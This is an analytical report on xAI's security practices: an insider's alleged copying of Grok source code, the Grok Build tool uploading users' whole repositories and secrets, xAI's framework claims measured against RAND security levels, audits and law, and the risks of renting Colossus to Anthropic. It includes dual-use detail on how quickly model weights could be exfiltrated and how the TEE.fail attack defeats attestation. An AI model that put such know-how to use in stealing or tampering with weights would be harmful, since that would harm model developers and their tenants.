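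xAI also says in the complaint that it runs background checks on employees and contractors who may access its data, trains its staff in security, encrypts their laptops and has passed an outside audit called SOC 2 (unrelated to the guard company). These are general measures, and they don't show who could open which files.

xAI gave more detail in its amended complaint against OpenAI. Beck Reed Riden reports that xAI claimed to restrict Grok's code and its data center specifications to a small group of engineers and executives. It also said that it required a second login step for cloud storage, limited transfers to outside systems and monitored unusual downloads.

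xAI had a legal reason to describe its controls favorably, since American law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it. No court has tested the description. Even if it is accurate, restricting code to a small group doesn't stop a thief who belongs to the group, and the limit on outside transfers either didn't cover Li's personal accounts or failed to block them.

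If the allegations are true, xAI's protection of its code in July 2025 fell short of SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop insiders. xAI may have guarded its model weights more tightly.

### Li's answer and the court's orders

According to xAI, Li admitted the copying in two meetings in mid-August, with his lawyer present, and again in a handwritten statement. He then agreed to let an outside expert examine his devices and accounts. But xAI says Li had changed the password to the most important account on the day the company first wrote to him, and his lawyer said Li no longer remembered it. The handwritten statement could be strong evidence, but xAI does not quote it in the complaint.

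The FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and told him he was the subject of a criminal investigation. At a hearing on September 2, his lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a restraining order but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Li has since invoked his Fifth Amendment right not to testify against himself in response to many of xAI's questions, so he hasn't given a full public account. xAI can ask the civil court to hold his silence against him, although it isn't a confession.

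Judge Rita Lin signed the order that day. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and passwords. It also barred him from working on generative AI for a competitor until xAI had confirmed that he no longer held its confidential information. Lin found the evidence strong enough for a temporary order, which requires much less proof than a finding of theft at trial.

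A week later she ruled that Li had to appear for questioning but could invoke the Fifth Amendment question by question. She was due to consider a longer-lasting injunction on December 2, 2025. There doesn't seem to be any public record of the hearing's result or of a criminal charge.

### The suit against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to get xAI's secrets. Besides Li, xAI named another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, who allegedly copied source code to his own device using AirDrop, Apple's short-range wireless transfer. Software that monitors only the company's internet connection would not detect such a copy.

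OpenAI replied in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that Li had never worked there and that xAI didn't allege he had sent OpenAI the code. It added that, by xAI's own account, Fraiture had deleted his copy before he started at OpenAI.

Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. On June 15 she dismissed it for good, writing that it would be "futile" to continue, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI had argued that OpenAI asked Li about his past projects to get him to steal. Lin considered the questions a routine part of hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

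These rulings clear OpenAI in that suit, but they don't decide whether Li took anything. According to the Daily Journal, Lin wrote in February that Li and Fraiture "transferred xAI's source code onto their personal devices". She was repeating xAI's allegation, not making a finding, because a judge at that stage has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true.

The suit also contains the only known link between these disputes and Colossus. Courthouse News reports that xAI alleged an unnamed senior finance executive took the "secret sauce" of its fast data center construction to OpenAI. In the amended complaint, xAI described this as a confidential expansion plan and claimed its methods for cabling, power and cooling as trade secrets. OpenAI answered that xAI had not plausibly alleged that the executive took anything. Such a plan would mostly help a competitor build faster. It could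 also help a saboteur, but no one claims that it went to anyone except OpenAI.

### What Grok Build sent to xAI

Grok Build is a command-line program that uses a Grok model on a remote server to read and edit code on a user's computer. Like every such tool, it has to send the model some code, but in July 2026 a researcher known as cereblab showed that it was sending far more than the model needed.

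For the tests, cereblab (2026), in *What xAI Grok Build CLI actually sends to xAI*, used version 0.2.93 with an ordinary consumer login. The researcher routed the program's traffic through an interception tool and set the computer to trust that tool's certificate, which made the encrypted requests readable, as Hyrax (2026) explains. The main tests went as follows:

- cereblab put a file with a unique marker in a project and told Grok Build to reply "OK" without reading any files. The program uploaded the project anyway. When cereblab unpacked the intercepted copy, it contained the marked file and the full history of changes to the project. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.
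- Grok Build then read a ".env" file containing a fake API key and a fake database password. Both went to the model uncensored, and again in an archive sent to storage.
- In a project with 12 GB of random files that Grok Build never opened, it sent about 192 KB to the model. It sent 5.10 GiB to storage, roughly 27,800 times as much, before cereblab stopped the test.
- Switching off the setting "Improve the model" made no difference. The setting controlled whether xAI could train on the data, and users had no similar switch for the upload.

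The files went to a storage area called "grok-code-session-traces", which xAI rented from Google's cloud. The project's history was arguably the worst part, because it can include a password that a programmer deleted years ago. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the tool did not upload files that the user had told the version-control system to ignore and had never saved to the project's history. In the same comparison, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex sent no copy of the project.

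*xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes a user's report that Grok Build had uploaded their whole home folder, including photos and a password manager's database. cereblab's tests don't confirm this, but it is possible if Grok Build treated the folder as a project. The tests prove that xAI's storage accepted the test files, but not that anyone at xAI read them or trained a model on them.

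### xAI's response

The analysis appeared on July 12, according to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*. The next day, the same version of the program stopped uploading projects because xAI had changed a setting on its servers. In six repeat tests, cereblab saw no uploads. The change protected people who hadn't installed an update, but a later version still contained the upload code, so xAI could have turned uploads back on the same way.

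xAI told consumers that they could use a "/privacy" command to stop it from keeping their data and to delete what it already had. When cereblab tested the command, it turned out to affect only what xAI kept, and not what the program sent. xAI also said that business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement had never had their code stored, and that it had stopped keeping other users' data by default from July 12. On July 15 it published Grok Build's source code, which lets outsiders see what the program can send, though they can't see what happens to the data on xAI's side.

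Musk promised that xAI would delete everything users had uploaded, "completely and utterly". Nobody outside the company can check that it did, although xAI demanded access to Li's devices to make sure he deleted its files. Deletion also doesn't make an exposed password safe again, and Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that developers may have to replace theirs.

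xAI doesn't seem to have explained why it collected whole projects, how long it kept them or how many people it affected. Musk said that keeping some data helps with fixing bugs. Gergely, in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, also guesses that a few engineers wanted to make debugging easier. That is plausible, but hardly any bug requires the full history of a customer's project. It is also a poor excuse if, as The Next Web reports, xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code.

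The problem was that xAI had copies of users' secrets that it could read. Gergely also criticizes xAI for sending them "unencrypted", which is misleading because the connection was encrypted, which is why cereblab needed an interception tool, and Google encrypts stored files by default.

### Why this was not a break-in

In the Grok Build case, xAI's own program sent the data over a channel xAI had built for that purpose, and no outsider broke in. To keep the files on users' computers, xAI had to collect less data, because better storage security wouldn't have stopped the uploads.

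The collection of other companies' code and working passwords would be valuable to a thief, who could use it to get into those companies' systems. An employee with access to it could do the same, and the number of people at xAI with that access isn't public. In 2025 an employee's ".env" file exposed xAI's private models to strangers, and a year later xAI was gathering such files from its users.

### One company's rules for code and machines

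xAI sets the rules on staff access, logging and data collection for both its code and its machines. At a lab that rents its computers, an engineer with wide access to the code would normally have no administrator's rights over the landlord's hardware. At xAI a single mistake in assigning access could in principle cover both.

It isn't known whether Li's access reached that far. He helped train Grok, so he could probably start jobs on the Memphis cluster, but researchers normally have that permission, and it gives them much less than control of the servers. xAI doesn't mention Colossus in its complaint against him.

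Renting computing power from a cloud provider probably wouldn't have prevented either case. Li allegedly copied files from a laptop to a personal account, and the owner of a data center wouldn't see that transfer. The Grok Build files were already in Google's cloud, where Google's guards and auditors could protect them from thieves but had no say in whether xAI collected them. OpenAI or Anthropic could have made the same mistakes while renting every chip they use.

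The cases are therefore better evidence about xAI's management than about Colossus. Nobody is accused of entering the Memphis buildings, tampering with a server or copying weights from the storage there. The cases also don't show how xAI separates its engineers' accounts from the systems that run the site. Li's case does raise a concern about how often xAI reviews its logs in Memphis. A thief with a fast connection could copy a model's weights in hours, so a review that took 17 days would come too late. xAI may well watch its storage servers more closely than its laptops, but it hasn't said so publicly.

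## What xAI has committed to in writing

xAI's main public promises about protecting its model weights are in a document it now calls its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. It has published four versions since February 2025, each with a short passage on information security. xAI doesn't mention Memphis, or any data center, in any of them.

### Four versions of the framework

In May 2024, xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Signatories promised to publish their plans for severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (xAI, 2025) has the same date. In it, xAI wrote that it intended to have security good enough to prevent Grok "from being stolen by a motivated non-state actor". The draft applied only to models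 that xAI had not yet begun to develop, and xAI promised an update within three months.

The update took six months, and xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report in the meantime. In the *Risk Management Framework* of August 20, 2025, xAI (2025) changed "intend to implement" to "has implemented" but didn't name any measure that protects the weights.

In December, xAI (2025) listed three security measures in its renamed *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*: encryption of the model weights, role-based access controls, and real-time monitoring for unauthorized transfers. xAI also said the document complied with SB 53, a new California law on AI transparency that took effect two days later.

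In the version of June 30, 2026, apparently the current one, xAI (2026) dropped the claim about non-state actors and the statement about California. Instead, it promised to keep a "Security Goal", a document that lists the attackers its defenses are meant for, and to review it at least once a year.

| Version | Attackers | Named measures for the weights | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Intends to stop "a motivated non-state actor" | None | Reviews by xAI itself |
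| August 2025 | Claims to stop the same attacker | None | Reviews by xAI itself |
| December 2025 | Same claim | Encryption, role-based access, real-time monitoring | Periodic audits by xAI's "risk owners" |
| June 2026 | A goal that includes criminals, insiders and states | The same three | SOC 2 Type II, an outside audit |

### Which attackers xAI says it can stop

Taken literally, xAI's 2025 claim amounts to SL3 on RAND's scale, the level for criminal syndicates and insiders, because both can act without state backing. If xAI meant only a lone professional hacker, the claim amounts to SL2. xAI never explained which it meant.

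xAI published the claim nine days after it discovered that Xuechen Li had allegedly copied its files, and eight days before it sued him. If its allegations are true, a motivated non-state actor had just taken Grok's source code. xAI could answer that it had only promised to protect "critical model information", meaning the weights. But it also told a court that the files could save a competitor billions of dollars, which suggests that they were critical too. xAI repeated the claim word for word in December, four months into the lawsuit.

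*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the claim "very implausible". It accepts Google DeepMind's statement that it had reached SL2 and guesses that OpenAI was slightly above that level. These are one observer's judgments, made without access to any of the companies. Still, if two larger and older labs were near SL2 in 2025, xAI is unlikely to have reached SL3, and it offered no evidence that it had.

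In the 2026 wording, xAI says only that it designs its defenses with "state-sponsored" attackers in mind, not that the defenses would stop them. This sounds more ambitious than the earlier claim because defending against the ordinary operations of leading state hackers would take SL4. But "state-sponsored" covers everything from a minor agency to the best hackers in the world, and naming intended opponents doesn't establish that xAI meets any RAND level. xAI also doesn't seem to have published the Security Goal itself. The new aim is so broad that it is almost impossible to disprove, whereas the earlier claim was specific and probably false.

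Attackers have also improved, by xAI's own account. In December 2025 it wrote that its models were worse at hacking than a human professional, but six months later it wrote that frontier models can give attackers meaningful help and make hacking easier for less skilled people. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies by a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, notes that Anthropic's Mythos model wrote working attacks on previously unknown software flaws, sometimes for less than $50 a run. RAND gave its SL2 attacker a budget of $10,000, which buys far more today than it did in 2024, so a defense that met SL2 then may no longer meet it.

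### The measures xAI names

Encryption makes the data on a stolen drive unreadable without the key. But a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so encryption offers much less protection against an administrator logged in to that server. xAI doesn't mention confidential computing, a technique that some chips support for keeping data encrypted even in memory.

With role-based access, a person's job determines which files they can open. The protection this gives the model weights depends on how many people have roles with access to them, and xAI does not give the number.

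Real-time monitoring is potentially the most useful of the three because a thief could copy a model's weights quickly. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes a "1.5T-scale" family of models, which presumably means 1.5 trillion weights. These would fill about 1.5 to 3 terabytes, depending on the precision at which xAI stores them. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could transfer a full copy in 20 to 40 minutes. The monitoring therefore has to block a suspicious transfer automatically, or at least alert someone immediately.

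RAND also recommended that labs keep the weights on a small number of systems, run a program to detect disloyal staff, and hire outside experts to try to steal the weights. None of these measures appear in xAI's text, though xAI may take all of them without saying so publicly. It does say that it tests its models by attacking them, but trying to persuade Grok to break its rules doesn't test the security of the systems that store its weights.

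xAI's model cards don't explain how the company protects Grok. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, covers misuse, loss of control and dangerous abilities. The Grok 4.6 card, from August, has twelve chapters, but none on this. Its cybersecurity chapter covers how well Grok can find and exploit flaws in other people's software. On its trust page, xAI promises "industry-leading safeguards", but that promise is about customers' data.

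### What the audits cover

SOC 2 is an auditing standard written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A company describes one of its systems and the measures that protect it, and an independent accounting firm checks the description. A Type I report covers the design of the measures on a single date. For a Type II report, the kind xAI mentions, the auditor also tests whether the measures worked over several months, for example by checking whether the company canceled former employees' badges as quickly as it had promised.

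Security is the only subject the audit has to cover. The company can add others, and OpenAI has added confidentiality, privacy and availability. A clean audit shows that the company follows sensible procedures, but the auditor hasn't tried to break in the way a criminal syndicate would, let alone a foreign intelligence service.

xAI doesn't seem to have said in public whether its SOC 2 report covers Memphis. The company chooses the boundaries of the system, and most readers of these reports are customers who want to know whether their own data is safe. If Colossus answers customers' requests, the auditor should have looked at who can enter those halls, because xAI runs them itself and can't refer to a landlord's audit. But xAI could leave out the halls where it only trains new models and still truthfully advertise a SOC 2 report. Those halls hold the unreleased weights. A customer who gets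 hold of the report should be able to settle the question by reading the description of the system.

Contextual AI, which runs its service on Google Cloud, has its own SOC 2 Type II audit and also refers customers to Google's certificates. It lists Google's SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports (a SOC 3 is a short version of a SOC 2 that anyone may read), a payment-card standard and two cloud-security schemes, and notes that they apply only to Google's infrastructure. The big cloud companies' reports generally list the locations they cover, so customers can check whether a particular site is included, but no such public list exists for Colossus.

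xAI also says that it based its security standards on NIST 800-171, which the US government wrote for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified federal information. The third revision, the one xAI cites, has sections on physical access, staff screening and suppliers. If xAI applied all of it in Memphis, it would have rules for escorting visitors and checking who may enter a server hall. But "based on" is weaker than "complies with", and xAI doesn't say where it applies the standard or who checks. Like RAND's scale, the standard is also mainly about secrecy and not about keeping a site running.

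### What California and Europe require

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework on its website and follow it. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer secures unreleased model weights against unauthorized transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders. The law applies wherever the weights are. For xAI, that includes Colossus 2, where SpaceX said xAI was training Grok-5. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which the Future of Life Institute compares with California's.

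xAI's text probably covers the required subject, but it is hard to call it detailed. Its description of how it protects the weights is one sentence long and names three measures that nearly any software company could claim. It mentions unauthorized transfer but not modification. A developer can digitally sign the weights to detect changes, and xAI doesn't say whether it does. It may leave out details that would help an attacker, but the law requires it to describe what kind of information it has removed and why. The June version contains no such explanation.

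SB 53 also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish its reasons within 30 days. xAI doesn't explain in the June text why it dropped its claim about non-state actors, though it may have done so elsewhere. It may have dropped the claim because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer carries out its framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, roughly what it costs to leave the first 100,000 chips at Colossus idle for eight hours. There seems to be no public action against xAI under the law.

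The law wouldn't necessarily reveal a theft either. A developer has to report stolen weights to the state only if the theft leads to someone's death or injury. It wouldn't have to report a theft by a competitor or a foreign government that quietly used the copy for its own research.

In 2025 xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the written commitment that comes closest to covering the Colossus buildings. Signatories commit to adequate cybersecurity for their models and the physical infrastructure throughout a model's life. They must also define which attackers they are defending against, which is where xAI got its Security Goal. Signatories have to give regulators a fuller version of their frameworks than they publish, so European officials may know more about the security of Colossus than people in Memphis do.

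### What SpaceX has to tell investors

When SpaceX applied to sell shares in 2026, it had to warn investors about risks at xAI. *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (Swift, 2026) describes frank disclosures about the legal and regulatory risks around Grok, but these disclosures don't commit the company to do anything about them.

SpaceX has firmer duties now that it is a listed company. Under rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, it must explain in its annual report how it manages cybersecurity risks and identify which directors oversee the work. It must also disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that the attack is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The government can delay the disclosure on national security grounds.

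SpaceX's first annual report since the listing is due in early 2027. It will also have to cover rockets and satellites, so it may include only a few lines about xAI and none about Memphis. The duty to disclose material attacks could be more useful. SpaceX would have trouble arguing that the theft of its best model was immaterial, but it could keep quiet about a leaked API key or an intruder who got into the Colossus network and took nothing.

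### Outside grades

The best-known grades for AI companies come from the Future of Life Institute. For its 2026 index, the institute collected public evidence on 37 indicators and sent each company a survey. Seven experts then gave letter grades in six areas, each grading only the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades.

xAI did badly and is getting worse. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, it got a D overall, with a score of 1.17, and came fourth of eight companies. By July 2026 it had fallen to an F, with 0.65, and was seventh of nine. Its grade for safety frameworks slipped from D+ to D. It also failed to return the survey for the first time, while five other companies answered.

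The F does not measure xAI's security. The institute says it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this information. The experts marked xAI down for other reasons, including Grok's generation of sexual images of minors and the lack of anyone with clear authority to act on the framework.

For its 2026 index, the institute also graded an outdated text, the August 2025 framework, which xAI had replaced in December. It stopped collecting evidence four weeks before the June version came out. xAI therefore got no credit for naming its three measures or an outside audit. With that credit, its grade for frameworks might have been slightly better, but still not good, because in June xAI still named no person or committee that could stop a release.

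AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, grades security separately. In July 2025 it gave xAI 0 percent for preparing for "extreme security", a category that counted for 12 percent of the total. OpenAI and Meta also got 0, Anthropic got 3 and Google DeepMind, the best, got 5. The standard is so strict that the zero doesn't distinguish xAI from most of its competitors. The score also came a month before xAI claimed to have security in place, when only the February draft was available. After the August version, AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the framework would reduce risk very little, mainly because of how xAI tests for dangerous behavior. xAI hadn't replied to that criticism when the article came out.

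### What other labs publish

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists protecting model weights as an element shared by twelve companies' policies, including xAI's. Google DeepMind is clearer than xAI about attackers because it ties RAND's security levels to what its models can do. The April 2026 version of its framework includes a middle step, SL3, for models that could greatly speed up AI research without automating it, according to the Future of Life Institute. But the framework adopts only RAND's goals, not the concrete measures that go with them, and the institute's experts criticized the lack of any audit of it. OpenAI is clearer than xAI about outside checks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has a separate chapter on security, and its *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which of three audits cover each of its business products. xAI could easily publish a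 similar table. OpenAI's table is organized by product, though, so it doesn't show whether the auditors have ever visited the data center in Abilene.

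## Outside users: Anthropic, Cursor and the US military

xAI built Colossus to train and run Grok, but other companies now use much of it. In late November 2026, Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reported that these two tenants were bringing in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. The US military also relies on Grok, though it probably runs the model mostly on computers elsewhere.

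### Why SpaceX rented out Colossus 1

By the spring of 2026 xAI was moving its training to Colossus 2 and had trouble combining the new site with Colossus 1. The causes were signal delays between the data centers and mismatched chips, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so a slow link or an older chip holds up all the others. Answering a user's question takes only a small group of machines, and the groups hardly need to communicate with each other. Colossus 1 was therefore worth more to a company with more users than it had the computing capacity to serve than to one trying to train the largest possible model.

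Anthropic had too many users for its computing capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but its usage and revenue grew at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter of 2026. On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, which has more than 300 MW of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Tom Brown, who runs Anthropic's computing, said it would also add machines at Colossus 2 during June. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly for inference, or running finished models for Claude's subscribers.

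The money is useful to SpaceX, whose AI business had an operating loss of more than $6 billion in 2025, four times the previous year's loss, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). Musk also changed his mind about Anthropic, whose AI he had called "misanthropic and evil" earlier in 2026. After meeting the team, he wrote that "no one set off my evil detector", as quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

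### The terms of the lease

The deal has grown a great deal since May. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared SpaceX's prospectus of June 12 with the registration statement that Anthropic filed in October for its own stock market listing:

| | SpaceX, June 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total | about $44 to $46 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
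| End of term | May 2029 | during 2029 |
| Earliest notice | about August 2026 | January and March 2027 |
| Earliest exit | early November 2026 | early April and end of May 2027 |

The October column has two dates for notice and exit because there are two agreements. Anthropic expected to have all the capacity by December 2026. The June prospectus mentioned about 325,000 chips across both complexes, so the later figures presumably cover many more chips.

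Either side can leave on 90 days' notice after the initial period. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term, and SpaceX told investors that the arrangement let it take back capacity for its own projects. SpaceX could therefore decide in January that it needs the chips for Grok, and Anthropic would have about three months to move.

The exit clause may also affect how much either company spends on protection. Separate halls, specially vetted technicians and a private network are easier to justify for a ten-year tenancy than a ten-month one. But a tenant paying $3.1 billion a month can afford them and has the bargaining power to ask for them.

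SpaceX didn't file the contracts themselves. When Securities and Exchange Commission staff asked about this, the company replied that it wasn't substantially dependent on Anthropic, because it could easily rent the machines to someone else. Investors can therefore see the price and exit terms in its filings, but not any security clauses.

### Cursor and the other tenants

Invezz (2026) reports that before its deal with Anthropic, xAI had agreed to supply computing power to Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, as part of a broader partnership. Anthropic then took all of Colossus 1, so any computing xAI still does for Cursor around Memphis must be at Colossus 2.

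SpaceX later signed a merger agreement with Cursor. According to Cape Fear Advisors, this was the only contract that SpaceX reported to investors as a material agreement between the June prospectus and the end of October. A merger removes the conflict of interest between Cursor and the owner of the computers it uses, but creates one for Cursor's users. Many of them are programmers who send Cursor their code and work at companies that compete with one of Musk's businesses. xAI's own coding tool uploaded whole projects in 2026, so they have good reason to ask which company's rules will apply to their code.

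Google also rents from SpaceX, although it has its own data centers. Reflection AI, an American startup that develops open models, agreed in June to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). Colossus 2 therefore differs from Colossus 1, where Anthropic is the only user. Several competitors may be working in the same complex, so xAI has to keep them off each other's machines as well as xAI's own.

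### Who controls what

Willison (2026) reproduces the passage in SpaceX's first public filing that describes the Anthropic contracts, which SpaceX calls "Cloud Services Agreements". The passage covers capacity, price and notice, but not who holds the keys or the logs. The table below shows how such agreements usually divide control, though Anthropic and SpaceX may have agreed on a different split.

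| | Usually controlled by | What a tenant can do | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Operator and its guards | Ask for separate halls, post its own staff | The operator can still let people in |
| Servers | Operator | Check the firmware, install its own software | Someone can tamper with the hardware |
| Network | Operator, apart from the tenant's software | Encrypt all traffic, limit what leaves | The operator can measure traffic or cut it off |
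| Encryption keys | Tenant, if it insists | Store them elsewhere and release them only to servers that pass a check | A running server holds keys in memory |
| Staff access | Operator for doors, tenant for logins | Demand vetting, escorts and approval by two people | The tenant relies on the operator to enforce the rules |
| Logs | Each side keeps its own | Copy its own logs to another site immediately | The operator can alter door and camera records |

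At Colossus, xAI is clearly responsible for the buildings and their guards, since it hired the guard contractor. It also owns or leases the servers. Responsibility for the items in the other rows depends on the contract.

### What encryption can and can't do

Because Anthropic uses the site for inference, the weights of finished Claude models must be stored there. If Anthropic encrypts the drives and keeps the keys in its own offices or at another provider, a technician who steals a drive can't read it, and neither can a repair shop that receives a broken one.

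A running server still holds decrypted weights that an administrator could read. Anthropic can keep administrator rights for itself, but xAI's technicians probably manage the baseboard management controllers, through which they could load different software. Anthropic can withhold its keys from any server that fails a check after a restart.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor and the AI chip encrypt data whenever it leaves the protected part of the hardware. They also use a secret key built in by the manufacturer to prove to the tenant that they are genuine and running the expected software. The tenant sends its own keys only after that proof. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design for confidential computing in June 2025, but that doesn't establish that Anthropic uses the method in Memphis.

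The method is also weakest against whoever owns the building. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered the secret keys the processor uses to prove it is genuine. A dishonest operator could use such keys to make a manipulated server pass the tenant's check. The researchers showed that the attack also undermined the protection of Nvidia's chips. Intel and AMD say their technology was never meant to stop such physical attacks.

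Large models run on many chips at once, and Nvidia advertises Vera Rubin, its 2026 generation, as the first to extend confidential computing to a whole rack. Epoch AI lists only older chips at the two complexes. On those machines, Anthropic may have to choose between full protection and speed, or rely on other measures.

### Staff and audits

Anthropic could send its own employees to Memphis to watch repairs, keep the records and stop technicians from opening servers without permission. But at the failure rate Meta recorded when it trained Llama 3, 220,000 chips would have around 100 faults a day. A few employees couldn't follow every repair, so they would have to concentrate on the machines that store complete copies of the weights.

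Audits seldom catch a person who is trying to deceive the auditor. A tenant can ask for surprise inspections and compare the operator's door records with its own list of repairs. These measures would make a secret visit harder to hide, but an inspector still can't establish what happened the night before an inspection.

These measures increase the number of people who would have to take part in stealing the weights, and the chance that one of them talks. This helps a lot in most cases, because thieves seldom have the whole company's support. The measures do not make the weights safe from a determined operator with unlimited time and physical access.

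### Would xAI steal from its tenant?

xAI's management seems unlikely to order the copying of Claude's weights. Copying them would be a crime, and if it came out, SpaceX would probably lose Anthropic, its largest customer, and would have to explain itself to its shareholders and every other tenant. The suspicion is understandable, because xAI competes directly with Claude and, as Musk has admitted, has used distillation on a competitor before. But xAI can attempt distillation on Claude from anywhere by sending it questions, and doesn't need to own the building to do so.

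An employee acting alone is a more realistic danger, as is an outsider who breaks into xAI's systems, where the same security protects several companies' models. xAI says it took 17 days to notice that one of its engineers had allegedly copied its source code. If xAI monitors the data center no more closely than that, Anthropic would be safer relying on its own logs.

Anthropic has for years rented machines from Google, which competes with it through Gemini, and Invezz lists further agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The main difference is that xAI has less experience as a provider, since it began renting out computing capacity on this scale only in 2026.

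Even without stealing anything, xAI can probably tell from electricity use and the volume of network traffic when Claude is busiest and how fast demand is growing, and perhaps when Anthropic is about to release a model. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic but not its volume. Anthropic could disguise the pattern by running useless calculations, but that would waste chips that are expensive to rent.

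Tenants also pose a risk to xAI. A tenant with full control of a server may be able to alter its firmware, and the change could remain when the next user takes over. xAI has to clean and check any machine it takes back, particularly one it plans to use for Grok.

### Anthropic's own standard

Anthropic calls its stricter set of protections ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3, and first applied it to a model in May 2025. (Its level numbers don't match RAND's.) Its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards, so the standard also covered rented sites. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

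In 2025 Anthropic's security measures included requiring a second person's approval before anyone could access the model weights, and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that stored them. The speed limits suit Memphis well, because copying a large model over a throttled connection could take months. But they work only if the data has to pass through a point that Anthropic controls, and a technician who attaches equipment directly to a server could avoid them.

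Anthropic designed ASL-3 mainly to stop criminals and other attackers without a state's resources, and left sophisticated insiders out of its scope. It is unclear whether ASL-3 covers an xAI technician, who has an insider's access to the hardware but works for a competitor, under vetting rules that Anthropic can negotiate but doesn't administer.

### The Pentagon's claim

The most important government statement about Colossus comes from an air pollution case. On April 14, 2026, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech over the gas turbines in Southaven that power Colossus 2. It wants xAI to pay penalties and to switch off the turbines until they have permits. On June 15, the federal government asked to join the case and have it dismissed.

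The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) quotes a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who calls Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". Stanley says Grok is one of four proprietary models able to support national security work, and one of three suitable for "mission-critical operations" on Secret and Top Secret networks. The military uses a version called the Grok Gov Model inside Maven, its system for analyzing intelligence and finding targets. Stanley says it enabled American forces to attack 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran.

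Stanley made these statements under oath, so they deserve more weight than a press release. But the quoted passages don't show how much of the work Grok did compared with Maven's other software, or how many targets the military would have hit without Grok. Stanley also had a reason to make Grok sound indispensable, because the declaration was meant to help end a lawsuit.

The plaintiffs and their lawyers rejected the argument. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, the environmental law group representing the NAACP, said that "this isn't about national security" and accused the government of protecting wealthy companies from pollution laws, according to Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI*. The NAACP objected above all to the idea that a company may break the law because the administration says so. *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications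 for Citizen Suits*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, describes the security concerns as "indefinite" and says the United States had never before intervened in such a suit against a private defendant to demand its dismissal.

### Memphis and the classified networks

Networks for Secret and Top Secret information are separate from the public internet and run in government-approved facilities. A company that supplies a model for them normally has to install a copy on approved computers. The Justice Department's summary of the facts doesn't place any of this classified work in Memphis or Southaven. The military's copy of Grok probably runs elsewhere and would keep running through a power cut at Colossus 2.

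Stanley wrote that if Colossus 2 shut down, xAI would lose capacity "to train and develop future, improved versions of Grok", as quoted by ESG Dive. The military would keep its current model and wait longer for the next one. That delay could matter in a war that lasts a year, but it would be a much smaller loss than software failing in the middle of an operation.

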